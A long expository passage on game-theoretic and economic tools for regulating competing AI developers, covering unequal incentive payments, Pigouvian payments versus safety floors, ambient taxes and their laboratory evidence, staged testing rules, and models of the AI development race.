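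The offers also have to be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if each agent sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about the other offers. In the example, B accepts just over 2 because it knows what A has been promised. If the offers were secret and the developers expected one another to be careful, the regulator would have an incentive to cut A's payment, because A would be careful without it. B therefore could not rely on A having been paid. If the regulator kept the payments confidential to avoid a dispute over unequal treatment, it would lose the guarantee it was paying for.

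### Equal treatment

A company could reasonably object to a rule that pays its competitor 6 and pays it nothing for doing the same thing. The law often requires public authorities to treat like cases alike, and a payment to one competitor can distort the market even where it is lawful. *Contracting for Coordination*, a survey lecture on this literature, also highlights the discrimination and inequality that follow when a principal protects itself against bad equilibria. Real AI developers are not identical, so a regulator could cite differences in size or risk to justify different payments. But this defence is weak, because Winter's result shows that payments can differ greatly even when companies are nearly identical.

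In the example, guaranteeing that all three developers are careful costs 18 with equal payments and 8 with unequal ones. This difference can decide whether the guarantee is worth having. If the regulator valued each careful developer at 5 instead of 10, making all three careful would be worth 15, so the regulator would pay 8 for it but not 18. A pessimistic regulator that had to pay everyone the same would then pay nothing and accept the risk that all three would be fast.

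Drawing lots for the three positions would give each developer the same expected payment, about 2.7, as long as the regulator announced the result before the developers chose. The actual payments would still be unequal, and a court or a losing company might not accept the draw as equal treatment.

A better solution is to promise all three developers the same payment for being careful, with the amount depending on how many of their rivals are careful. Each careful developer would receive just over 6 if neither rival is careful, just over 2 if one is, and nothing if both are. Each developer then does better by being careful whatever its rivals do, so all three are careful and the regulator pays nothing. Even if some of them unexpectedly chose to be fast, the regulator would owe at most just over 6 in total. A fine of just over 6 for being fast would have the same effect if the developers believed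 that the regulator would collect it.

Economists know that such conditional offers are powerful. Segal found in 1999 that a principal can achieve an efficient outcome if each agent's contract may depend on messages from the others. Chan notes that contracts which depend on other agents' actions would easily produce a single equilibrium in most such models, and would also let the principal keep the entire surplus. He and others exclude such contracts because many principals can only deal with each partner separately. This restriction makes sense for a company that can't write its customers' behaviour into a competitor's contract. It is less convincing for a regulator that supervises the whole industry, although the regulator would have to know which developers had really been careful.

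### Between the best and the worst

A regulator may have some idea of how likely each equilibrium is. If it pays nothing, and the developers are then all careful with probability q and all fast otherwise, its expected payoff is 30q. Paying for the guarantee gives it just under 22, so paying is worthwhile only if q is below about 73%.

Wang and colleagues show that a leader who ignores the probability of each equilibrium can forgo an arbitrarily large average payoff. In their example, the leader has three options, and under each the followers play one of three equally likely equilibria. With numbers chosen for illustration, the first option gives the leader 100, 0 or −100, the second always gives 0, and the third gives 99, 99 or −1. An optimistic leader, who assumes the best equilibrium, chooses the first option and gets 0 on average. A pessimistic leader, who assumes the worst, chooses the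 second and also gets 0. Both reject the third option, which gives about 66 on average, and scaling up the payoffs makes this gap as large as one likes.

A regulator that doesn't know the probabilities can use Chan's main result. His principal may charge agents as well as pay them, so in the careful-or-fast game the regulator would pay A and B as before and charge C slightly less than the 2 that C gains from being careful when A and B are careful. The total cost is then just over 6. Chan proved that an offer of this kind is optimal under every selection rule at least as pessimistic as potential maximisation, including the worst case. Potential maximisation assumes that the players end up where the game's potential is highest.

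The potential of the careful-or-fast game is 0 if no developer is careful, −6 if one is, −8 if two are and −6 if all three are, so without payments it is highest when all three are fast. Each payment to a careful developer adds to the potential. Once the payments total more than 6, for instance just over 2 to each developer, the potential is highest when all three are careful. A developer that receives just over 2 prefers to be careful even if it thinks each rival is only 50% likely to be careful. Paying each developer just over 2 costs the same in total as Chan's offers and treats everyone alike. However, it works only if the developers are at least this confident that their rivals will be careful, whereas Chan's offers work even if the developers start out expecting everyone to be fast.

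Chan also shows that the offers can cost more than necessary under less pessimistic selection rules. A regulator with good reason to expect cooperation may do better with small equal payments, or with none.

### Whether it still pays to move first

Moving first does not hurt a leader that faces a single follower, in von Stengel and Zamir's sense, even compared with the correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. With several followers, an optimistic leader still expects to do no worse by moving first. It can commit to the strategy it plays in its best equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and it assumes that the followers' response will give it at least the same payoff.

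A pessimistic leader can lose by moving first. Suppose the regulator cannot pay developers but can send inspectors to all three at a total cost of 4. The inspectors prevent harm worth 6 at each fast developer. They also make being fast less profitable, which adds 7 to the advantage of being careful. The regulator still values each careful developer at 10.

If the regulator and the developers all choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for the regulator to send no inspectors and for all three developers to be careful, which gives the regulator 30. All fast is not stable, because the regulator would respond by sending inspectors, and the developers would then rather be careful. Once the regulator has committed to sending none, it can no longer respond, so all fast is again an equilibrium of the developers' game, and the regulator gets 0 from it. A pessimistic regulator would therefore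 commit to sending inspectors, which guarantees that everyone is careful but leaves it with 26. It could do slightly better by committing to inspect with a probability of just over 6/7, which guarantees about 26.6, but this is still less than the 30 it gets when everyone chooses at the same time.

The regulator loses here because a fixed choice stops it from reacting to the developers. A conditional rule would avoid this. If the regulator could commit to sending inspectors whenever it found a fast developer, it would keep the threat and never have to carry it out.

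### Recommendations from the leader

The leader could also try to coordinate the followers by giving them advice. In a model that Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019) describe in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* and credit to Vincent Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk, the leader commits to a correlated strategy. It announces the probability p(x, y) of every combination of its own choice x and the followers' choices y, draws one combination at random and tells each follower only its own part. For every recommendation yᵢ that follower i might receive, and every alternative zᵢ, the probabilities must satisfy

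Σ p(x, y)[uᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, zᵢ, y₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all x and all choices y₋ᵢ of the other followers. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, that nobody gains by ignoring a recommendation, but it applies only to the followers because the leader is bound by its commitment.

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to release a new system now or wait for more tests. If both wait, each earns 6. If only one releases, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both release, they compete so fiercely that neither earns anything. This game has three Nash equilibria. In the two without random choices, one developer waits and the other releases. In the third, each waits with a probability of two thirds. On average 1.33 developers then wait, but there is a one-in-nine chance that both release.

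The regulator can do better with private recommendations. Half the time, it tells both developers to wait. Otherwise it tells one, chosen with equal probability, to release and the other to wait. A developer told to wait knows there is a two-thirds chance that its rival was told the same. Waiting then earns it 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ ≈ 4.67, the same as releasing (7 × ⅔ ≈ 4.67), so it has no reason to disobey. A developer told to release knows its rival will wait, so releasing earns it 7 and waiting only 6. On average 1.5 developers wait, and they never both release.

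Castiglioni and colleagues note that correlated recommendations give the leader no more than an ordinary commitment does when there is only one follower. They may give it more when there are several, as in this example. The leader can never do worse with them than in its favourite Nash equilibrium, because it can always recommend that equilibrium.

This model is still optimistic, because it assumes that followers will obey whenever obeying is an equilibrium. In the careful-or-fast game, the regulator can recommend that everyone be careful, and obeying is an equilibrium. But if each developer expects the other two to ignore the advice, ignoring it is the best response. The recommendation may well make the careful outcome more likely by giving the developers something to coordinate on, but it doesn't guarantee that outcome. The payments of just over 6 and just over 2 do guarantee the careful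 outcome, even against unwanted correlated equilibria, because each developer can rule out being fast by reasoning step by step.

### How hard the calculation is

Coniglio and colleagues compare the difficulty of the optimistic and pessimistic problems when the leader may choose at random, as a regulator does when it schedules surprise inspections. In the table below, "fast" means the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. "Hard" means no method is fast for all games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Hard to approximate" means that, again unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the leader a payoff within a reasonable factor of the best one.

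| Followers | Optimistic, no random choices by followers | Optimistic, random choices allowed | Pessimistic, no random choices by followers | Pessimistic, random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Two | Fast | Hard to approximate | Hard | Hard to approximate |
| Three or more | Fast | Hard to approximate | Hard to approximate | Hard to approximate |

If the followers make definite choices, an optimistic leader can go through every combination of those choices. For each one, it solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, to find its best strategy among those that make the combination an equilibrium. Then it takes the best result. A pessimistic leader must also make sure that no worse equilibrium exists under the same strategy, so it must give at least one follower a reason to abandon each worse combination. It can choose a different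 follower for each, and the number of ways to choose grows extremely fast. The careful-or-fast regulator faced a small version of this problem when it chose whom to pay first. For the games Chan studies, his ordering by weights solves the problem immediately.

These results describe what happens as games grow, but a regulator with a handful of developers faces a small game. Basilico and colleagues point out that if the regulator chooses from a finite list of rules and the developers do not randomize their choices, the regulator can solve both problems by trying every combination. With 1,000 possible rules and five developers that have four options each, there are about a million combinations. Checking whether one combination is an equilibrium takes 15 comparisons, so a laptop can check them all in seconds. A finite list also avoids the problem of a limit that no rule attains, because one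 of the listed rules must have the best worst case. The approach becomes impractical with many developers, since 20 of them would have about a trillion combinations of choices under each rule.

If the developers may choose at random, the regulator needs more advanced methods. In tests on the optimistic problem, Basilico and colleagues found exact solutions for a leader and two followers with up to nine options each. With more than 40 options each, or over 64,000 outcomes, they found solutions within 35% of the best possible. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a handful of developers with a short list of options. The regulator also has to obtain the payoffs, and the calculation for five developers uses about five million of them.

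## Taxes, standards and what the regulator must know

No regulator will have five million payoffs to work with. Some rules need far less information because they leave part of the calculation to the developers. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed the best known of these about a century ago. Under his rule, the regulator charges each company for the harm it does to others, or pays it for the benefit it brings them, and lets the company decide the rest.

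### Paying for the benefit to others

In the three-developer effort example with a = 1, g = 0 and e = 1.5, each developer chooses an effort of 1, although their joint payoff is highest when each chooses 4. Each unit of a developer's effort is worth 2 × 1.5 = 3 to its two rivals together, which the developer ignores. A payment of 3 per unit of effort equals this benefit, so each developer then chooses 1 + 3 = 4.

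A charge of 3 for each unit a developer falls short of 4 gives the same incentive. The payments cost the regulator 36 in total, whereas the charge costs it nothing and collects nothing once every developer has reached 4.

The regulator only needs to know e to set the payment. Suppose the developers value their own effort at 0, 1 and 2 per unit, and the regulator can't tell which is which. A payment of 3 leads them to efforts of 3, 4 and 5, which give a joint payoff of 25 (not counting the payments), the highest possible. If the regulator instead required each developer to make an effort of at least 4, all three would do exactly 4 and the joint payoff would be 24. The minimum makes the developer with the least interest in safety do more than is worthwhile, and it gives the most interested developer no reason to go beyond 4.

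### A payment or a floor

The payment is less reliable if the regulator misjudges how developers react to one another. Suppose all three developers again have a = 1, and the regulator believes that g = 0 and pays 3. The table compares the results with those of a floor of 4. The payoffs include e = 1.5 but not the regulator's payments.

| | Substitutes (g = −0.5) | No interaction (g = 0) | Complements (g = 0.5) |
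|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with a payment of 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 8 |
| Effort with a floor of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each developer's payoff with the payment | 3.56 | 8 | 32 |
| Each developer's payoff with the floor | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Effort with the highest joint payoff | 2 | 4 | As high as possible |

The floor results in an effort of 4 in every case, because no developer would choose that much effort without a payment. Even when efforts are complements and both rivals are at 4, a developer with no floor or payment would choose only 3.

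However, the developers are better off with the mistaken payment than with the floor in both cases where the regulator is wrong about g. The regulator set a target of 4 because it believed that g = 0, but the best target changes with g. When efforts interact, each unit of effort benefits a developer's rivals by 2e plus g times their average effort. If g = −0.5, the correct payment is therefore 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, which leads to an effort of 2.

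The floor is the safer choice if the target has a basis outside the developers' payoffs. Suppose engineers have found that the risk of a serious accident to the public is acceptable at an effort of 4 and rises steeply below it. The regulator then doesn't need to know a, g or e, but it must know the target and be able to tell whether each developer has reached it. A payment for every unit of effort requires finer observation than a floor does. Under either rule, the regulator can secure only the effort it can measure. If it counts weeks of testing, for example, a developer can fill 20 weeks with poor tests.

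Martin Weitzman set out the general version of this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose g = 0 and the regulator doesn't know whether a is 0 or 2. A payment of 3 leads to an effort of 3 or 5, while a floor of 4 always leads to 4. If each unit of effort is worth 3 to others at every level, the payment gives the right effort in both cases. Now suppose the benefit of another unit is still 3 at an effort of 4, but falls by 3 for each unit that effort rises. The ideal efforts are then 3.75 and 4.25, so the floor misses by 0.25 in each case and the payment by 0.75. The two rules do equally well when the benefit of another unit falls as fast as its cost rises, which here is by 1 per unit.

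Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain Weitzman's result in terms of costs. If the cost of another unit hardly rises with the quantity, a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity. Strategic complementarity among developers similarly enlarges the error. If the regulator underestimates a by 0.5, the payment makes each developer overshoot the target by 0.5/(1 − g), which is 0.33 with g = −0.5, 1 with g = 0.5 and 10 with g = 0.95. A regulator with a fixed target therefore has more reason to prefer a floor when greater effort by one developer strongly increases the others' efforts.

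A charge on shortfalls alone lies between the two. If the regulator charges 3 for each unit below 4 and pays nothing for effort above 4, effort no longer rises to 8 with complements, because the incentive stops at 4. With substitutes, effort still falls to 2.67. A charge of 5 per missing unit is enough to produce an effort of 4 in all three columns of the table. At that rate the charge works as a minimum standard, provided the regulator can detect shortfalls and collect the money.

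### When only the total is visible

A regulator can sometimes see how much harm an industry does but not which developer caused it. For instance, it might be able to estimate how much fraud criminals commit with AI-written messages but not trace each message to a model. Guerreiro and colleagues list this difficulty of attribution among the reasons liability for harm may deter developers too little.

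Employers have the same problem when they can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) offers one solution, a forcing contract, which penalises everyone if the team misses its target. In the effort example with g = 0, the regulator could fine each developer 10 if total effort is below 12. An effort of 4 each is then an equilibrium, because a developer that cut back to 1 would save 4.5 but be fined 10. An effort of 1 each is also an equilibrium, because a developer that raised its effort to 10 to reach the target alone would lose 40.5 to avoid a fine of 10. There are many other equilibria, such as efforts of 3, 4 and 5.

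Kathleen Segerson proposed a different charge in 1988 for water pollution from many farms, which a regulator can measure in the river but not at each field. Every polluter pays

t × (total pollution − target),

where t is the harm that one more unit of pollution does. In the effort example, each developer would pay 3 for every unit by which the total falls short of 12. An extra unit of a developer's own effort then saves it 3 whatever the others do, so its best response is always 4. As Spraggon (1999) stresses in a doctoral thesis on these instruments, Segerson's charge makes the target the only equilibrium, whereas it is one of many under Holmström's contract.

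Developers who do their part still pay the full charge. If two developers choose 4 and the third chooses 1, all three pay 9. The regulator collects 27, although the missing effort was worth only 9 to the other two. The regulator must also be careful about refunding the money, because a developer has less reason to avoid a shortfall if it receives part of what the others pay for it. Alpizar (2004) describes a similar dispute about a proposal to fine one polluter chosen at random. Critics showed that if polluters are indifferent to risk, the proposal works only if the regulator does not give the money from the fine to the other polluters.

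Segerson's formula pays polluters when the total is better than the target, which gives them an incentive to act together. If the three developers formed a coalition, each extra unit of effort would earn the coalition 3 × 3 = 9 from the regulator, and each developer would choose 13 units instead of 4. Lars Hansen therefore proposed keeping only the charge, so that a coalition would have no reason to go beyond 4.

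### Laboratory tests of charges on the total

Ammar, Ennasri and Willinger (2011), in *Performance of the ambient tax*, note that no regulator had yet used such a tax in the field, so the evidence comes from laboratories. John Spraggon ran some of the first experiments, published in 2002 as *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, and used the same design again in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (2007).

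Six participants each chose a number from 0 to 100. A higher number earned the participant more but harmed outsiders more, so without a charge everyone would do best to choose 100. With the charge, each participant paid 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeded 150, and received 0.3 for every unit below. The best choice was then 25, whatever the others did. Over 25 rounds, the group total averaged 158 across three groups whose members knew one another's payoffs.

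These groups came close to the target, although many individuals did not make the predicted choice. The earlier experiments had the same result, so some participants who chose correctly still paid large fines. Spraggon's thesis attributes the deviations to a preference for equal outcomes and to error.

Groups did worse when their members differed. Spraggon gave three participants a maximum of 125 and a best choice of 50, and the other three a maximum of 75 and a best choice of 0. Even with full information, those with the higher maximum cut back too far, to 35 on average, while the others chose 22 instead of 0. When participants knew neither the size of their group nor the others' earnings, the average total rose to 197. Some of those with the higher maximum then went bankrupt, because they were paying for other people's excess as well as their own cuts. With only three groups in each condition,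 the exact figures are uncertain. But *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* also found that the mix of firm sizes affects how groups behave, although earlier theory implied that it should not.

The harm in Spraggon's experiments fell on outsiders, whereas in Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, the polluters harmed one another. This is closer to the situation of AI developers who all suffer when one causes an accident. Segerson's charge, which includes a payment for beating the target, left participants worse off than no regulation, and its effects varied widely. Ammar and colleagues put its efficiency at −41%, where 0% is the outcome predicted without regulation and 100% is the best possible outcome. A charge without the payment reached 80%. The payment may have encouraged groups to cut pollution too far, since participants who harm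 one another gain from both the payment and the reduced harm when everyone cuts back.

Ammar and colleagues then compared harm to outsiders with harm to the participants themselves in one experiment, which used the charge but not the payment. Groups of six played ten rounds without the charge and ten with it. Each participant chose a number from 0 to 30, and the best choice was 30 without the charge and 20 with it. The charge worked about equally well for both kinds of harm. This suggests that harm among polluters does not by itself undermine a charge on the total, but the experiment did not test whether a version that also pays groups for beating the target would be safe.

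Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, tested a version with a limit on what each participant could lose. They divided 156 students into groups of six, told them they managed firms that polluted a shared water source, and gave each student a subsidy of 400 in every round. In one condition, each student paid 52 for every unit by which the group's total pollution exceeded 18. In another, students lost their subsidy at the same rate but could not lose more than the 400. The limit creates a second equilibrium at a total of 36, where everyone has lost the whole subsidy and nobody can win any of it back by polluting less alone. The students did not settle at this equilibrium, and average pollution was almost the same as with the unlimited charge.

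In a third condition, students could protect their subsidy by buying a clean technology, whatever the group did. The share who bought it rose from 7% to 50%. Pollution hardly changed, and students could have reduced it more cheaply by using fewer inputs in production. An AI regulator might well want to offer a similar exemption to developers that adopt an approved safety tool, because fining a careful developer for its rivals' failures would be unfair. The experiment suggests that such an exemption can be expensive if the tool is not the cheapest way to reduce harm.

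| Experiment | Target | Average total without the charge | Average total with the charge | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraggon, identical participants | 150 | 600 (predicted) | 158 | 96% |
| Spraggon, unequal participants | 150 | 600 (predicted) | 170 | 85% |
| Ammar and colleagues, harm to outsiders | 120 | 169 | 124 | 86% |
| Ammar and colleagues, harm to one another | 120 | 170 | 129 | 84% |
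| Palm-Forster and colleagues, unlimited charge | 18 | 34.2 | 19.5 | 75% |
| Palm-Forster and colleagues, limited to the subsidy | 18 | 34.2 | 19.7 | 77% |
| Palm-Forster and colleagues, limited, with exemption | 18 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 38% |

Efficiency can be low even when the total is close to the target, because it also depends on who makes the cuts and how. The Spraggon rows are for groups with full information.

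The equilibrium therefore predicts the behaviour of groups well and that of individuals less well. All of these groups had six members, and the experimenters knew exactly how much harm each unit caused. A regulator of AI developers would have to estimate the harm, and the developers might not accept its estimate.

### When developers and the regulator disagree about risk

A charge for actual harm influences a developer only through the harm the developer expects. Guerreiro and colleagues use a model with one developer and two periods to examine what happens when the developer expects less harm than the regulator does. In the first period, the developer can release a new AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to provide information about the system's risks. In the second, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw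 it.

Suppose that a full release would earn the developer 10, which is also what the system is worth to its users. The regulator expects the release to cause harm worth 15 to society, while the developer expects only 6. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects a profit of 4 and releases the system, although the regulator expects a net loss of 5. If the regulator instead charged 2.5 times the actual harm, this developer would expect to pay 15, the same as the regulator's estimate of the harm, and would not release the system. But a developer that expected harm of 3 would still go ahead, and no multiple would stop a developer that expected no harm.

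The regulator could instead charge 15 at release, based on its own estimate. No developer would pay 15 to earn 10, whatever it believed about the risk, so an up-front charge can produce the right decision about the final release. It works less well for the earlier test, because an optimistic developer thinks the test will probably show that the system is safe. The developer therefore values the test more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people in it.

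To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to each developer's optimism, which it can't observe. Asking developers would not help, because in the model a developer could reduce its charge by pretending to be more pessimistic. If the regulator sets one rate per test user for all developers, the most optimistic will still test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

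The solution that Guerreiro and colleagues propose is a rule with two stages.

- Before the first release, the regulator compares the system's expected benefits with its expected harm, including the harm to people who don't use it. If the benefits are larger, the developer may release the system to everyone. If not, the regulator allows only a test and limits the number of users.
- After the test, the regulator repeats the comparison with the new information. It then approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

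The limit on the test balances the value of the information against the harm that the test itself may do. Let N be the size of the population and κ the number of test users that guarantees an informative result. With a smaller number μ, the chance of an informative result is (μ/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the expected later gain per person from acting on an informative result, divided by the expected net harm of adding one more user to the test. The best number of test users is then

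μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ if the formula gives more than that. For example, let N be 100 million, κ 10 million, α ½ and Λ 0.02. The regulator should then allow 100,000 test users, which gives a 10% chance of an informative result. A developer that is optimistic enough to put Λ at 0.04 would want 400,000 users.

The regulator does not need to know exactly how optimistic each developer is. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants to test on at least 100,000 people, and a limit of 100,000 leads them all to test on exactly that number. The limit works for the same reason as the floor of 4 in the effort example, where the regulator also knew in which direction the developers would depart from the target but not how far. The limit would fail for a developer more pessimistic than the regulator, which might test on fewer than 100,000 people.

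A suitably designed tax could have the same effect. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that charges nothing if a developer chooses the best number of test users, and takes away everything the developer could gain from choosing any other number. Developers' beliefs then make no difference, because none would choose a number that incurs the tax. A tax with the same rate for every user fails when beliefs are hidden.

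The case for the two-stage rule is stronger if developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a system earns 8 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, so society would be better off without the system. But if the developer can pay no more than the 8 it has earned, it expects to pay only 0.8 and releases the system, even if it fully agrees with the regulator about the risk. An up-front charge still prevents the final release, but again allows tests that are too large. The two-stage rule prevents both the release and the oversized tests.

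The main objection is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate of the harm. If the developer's estimate is better, the rule will delay or block systems that would have done more good than harm. They accept that liability for actual harm works well when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator and the two don't disagree much. In their view, the American reliance on liability rests on the assumption that both conditions hold, while the bans and supervised trials in the European Union's AI Act are closer to their own rule. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether developers are optimistic about AI because they know more or because they want to sell it.

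Developers may also test voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point to the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release. In their model, developers also test voluntarily when they would suffer from the harm themselves, but they run larger tests than the regulator would like.

With several developers, tests could create a spillover that this model leaves out. If one developer's test also reveals the risks of its rivals' similar systems, each has a reason to wait for the others to test first. Tests would then be strategic substitutes, and developers would test too little. A limit on the number of test users would not correct this, so the regulator would also have to require a minimum amount of testing.

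### What a regulator can learn from responses

A regulator can also learn about the developers by changing the rule and observing how they respond. Suppose it knows that the three developers in the effort example are identical, but does not know a or g. Without a payment, each makes an effort of 2, which could mean that a = 1 and g = 0.5, or that a = 2 and g = 0. If the regulator then pays 1 per unit of effort and effort rises to 4, each unit of payment adds two units of effort, so g must be 0.5. If effort had risen only to 3, g would be 0. Two observations are enough here, as long as nothing else changes between them.

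If the developers differ, changing a common payment shows only how each responds overall, not who influences whom. To learn that, the regulator would have to change the payments one at a time. If it pays only the first developer an extra 1 per unit, with g = 0.5, that developer adds 1.2 units of effort and each rival adds 0.4. The rivals' payments have not changed, so their response must come from the first developer's effort, and part of the first developer's own increase comes from theirs. With n developers, the regulator needs n such trials and must measure n responses in each.

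This is harder in practice than in the example. A payment to one developer raises the same legal problems as the unequal payments in divide-and-conquer offers. And if all three developers do more after news of an accident, the regulator may mistake their common reaction to the news for influence between them.

Without spillovers, learning is much easier. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, each follower has one of K hidden types, which determines its payoffs and is redrawn at random each round. The leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the type is. The paper measures the leader's regret, the payoff it loses over T rounds because it doesn't know the best choice from the start. With suitable methods, regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from smaller factors, so the average loss per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

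The number of followers matters little if the leader can see their types after each round. If it can see only their actions, the guarantees are much weaker and worsen either exponentially with the number of followers or as a power of that number, with an exponent equal to half the number of options the leader has.

These results depend on the assumption that no follower's actions affect another follower's payoff. Each follower's best response then depends only on its own type and the leader's choice, so the leader can divide its possible choices into regions within which each type of each follower keeps the same best response. Suppose there are ten followers, each with two possible types and four actions, and the leader mixes between two options. There are about a trillion ways to assign an action to each type of each follower, but the paper's formula implies that only on the order of 100,000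 of them, ignoring constant factors, can be best responses to some choice by the leader.

With spillovers, the same type of developer may act differently depending on its rivals. A developer that cuts back on safety may have become less interested in it, or may expect its rivals to cut back. If the followers' game has several equilibria, behaviour can change even when the developers' types and the rule stay the same. The leader then has to learn both what each developer wants and how the developers form expectations about one another.

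The number of rounds is a more basic limit. An online platform can change its terms every day and collect hundreds of observations in a year. A regulator that revises its rule once a year needs four years of observations to halve the average loss it had after the first year, and the developers and their systems will have changed by then. Such a regulator has good reason to prefer rules that work without detailed knowledge of the developers' payoffs, such as a floor based on accident risk or a limit on the size of a first release.

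## How one AI developer's safety choice affects the others

In the effort example, e stood for the direct benefit of a rival's safety effort and g for its influence on a developer's own effort. AI developers affect one another in at least four ways: a catastrophe could harm all of them, they compete for commercial leadership, they learn from one another's releases, and their systems may fail together because developers build them alike.

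### Four channels

The threat of a shared catastrophe gives each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, which makes e positive. Whether rivals' safety also changes a developer's own incentive to be careful depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each of three developers could cause the catastrophe independently. A developer that lowers its own risk benefits only if neither rival causes the catastrophe anyway. If each rival has a 1% risk of causing it, there is a 98% chance that neither will, but if each has a 30% risk, the chance is only 49%. Careless rivals therefore weaken a developer's reason to be careful, which makes safety efforts complements, although the effect is negligible when the risks are small. Efforts are substitutes if they add up to a common level of protection and each further unit of effort helps less than the last, because a developer can then rely on what the others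 have done.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the least careful developer alone determines the risk. A developer that is more careful than that lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium without random choices, all developers therefore choose the same level of caution, even if some want to win much more than others. The developer that most wants to win determines which levels are possible, and everyone being as reckless as they can is always an equilibrium.

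When one developer speeds up, its rivals become less likely to win the contest for leadership. Its speed also affects how much they gain by speeding up themselves. Suppose a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total speed of all developers. If two developers both have a speed of 1, either can raise its chance by 2.4 percentage points by speeding up to 1.1. If its rival has slowed to 0.5, the same increase adds only 2.1 points, so restraint by one makes hurrying less attractive to the other. With three developers, restraint by one makes hurrying more attractive to the others, because the same increase adds 2.2 points if both rivals have a speed of 1 and 2.3 if one of them has slowed to 0.5.

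Developers' safety efforts become substitutes when they can learn from a rival's release, just as when they can learn from its tests. But what they learn is useful only if their systems have something in common with the rival's.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) cites earlier work which found that developers adapt most advanced language systems from a small set of general-purpose models, so nearly all of these systems may inherit the same flaws. One flaw could then disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. When systems are similar, a developer also learns more from a rival's release, which favours waiting. But both systems are also more likely to be safe and compete for the same customers, which makes an early lead more valuable.

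### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models AI development as a contest that can end in disaster for every team. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − h to every other team, where h measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

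Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth hs. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when hs/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(hn),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 1 and h = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If h falls to ½, two teams take no risk at all, while five teams still take a risk of 60%.

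In this model, two teams' safety efforts are complements. A team with a careful rival is more likely to win, so it has more reason to make sure its own AI works. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, describes the same process in reverse, where each firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to cut it too.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and h = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* points out that information can also reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

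### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. One likely reason is that a firm with many rivals will probably not be the one to build AGI, so its own spending on safety will probably make no difference.

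When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose that winning is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and that the first AGI system has a 30% chance of causing one. A firm that wins can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But it can expect −90 if a rival wins, which is 70 worse, so it races. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well take part and hope to win.

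The expected damage of 90 cancels out of this comparison because it is the same whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treats the shared catastrophe in the race to AGI as cancelling out of the equilibrium conditions. On this view, a large common danger makes everyone worse off without giving anyone a reason to slow down.

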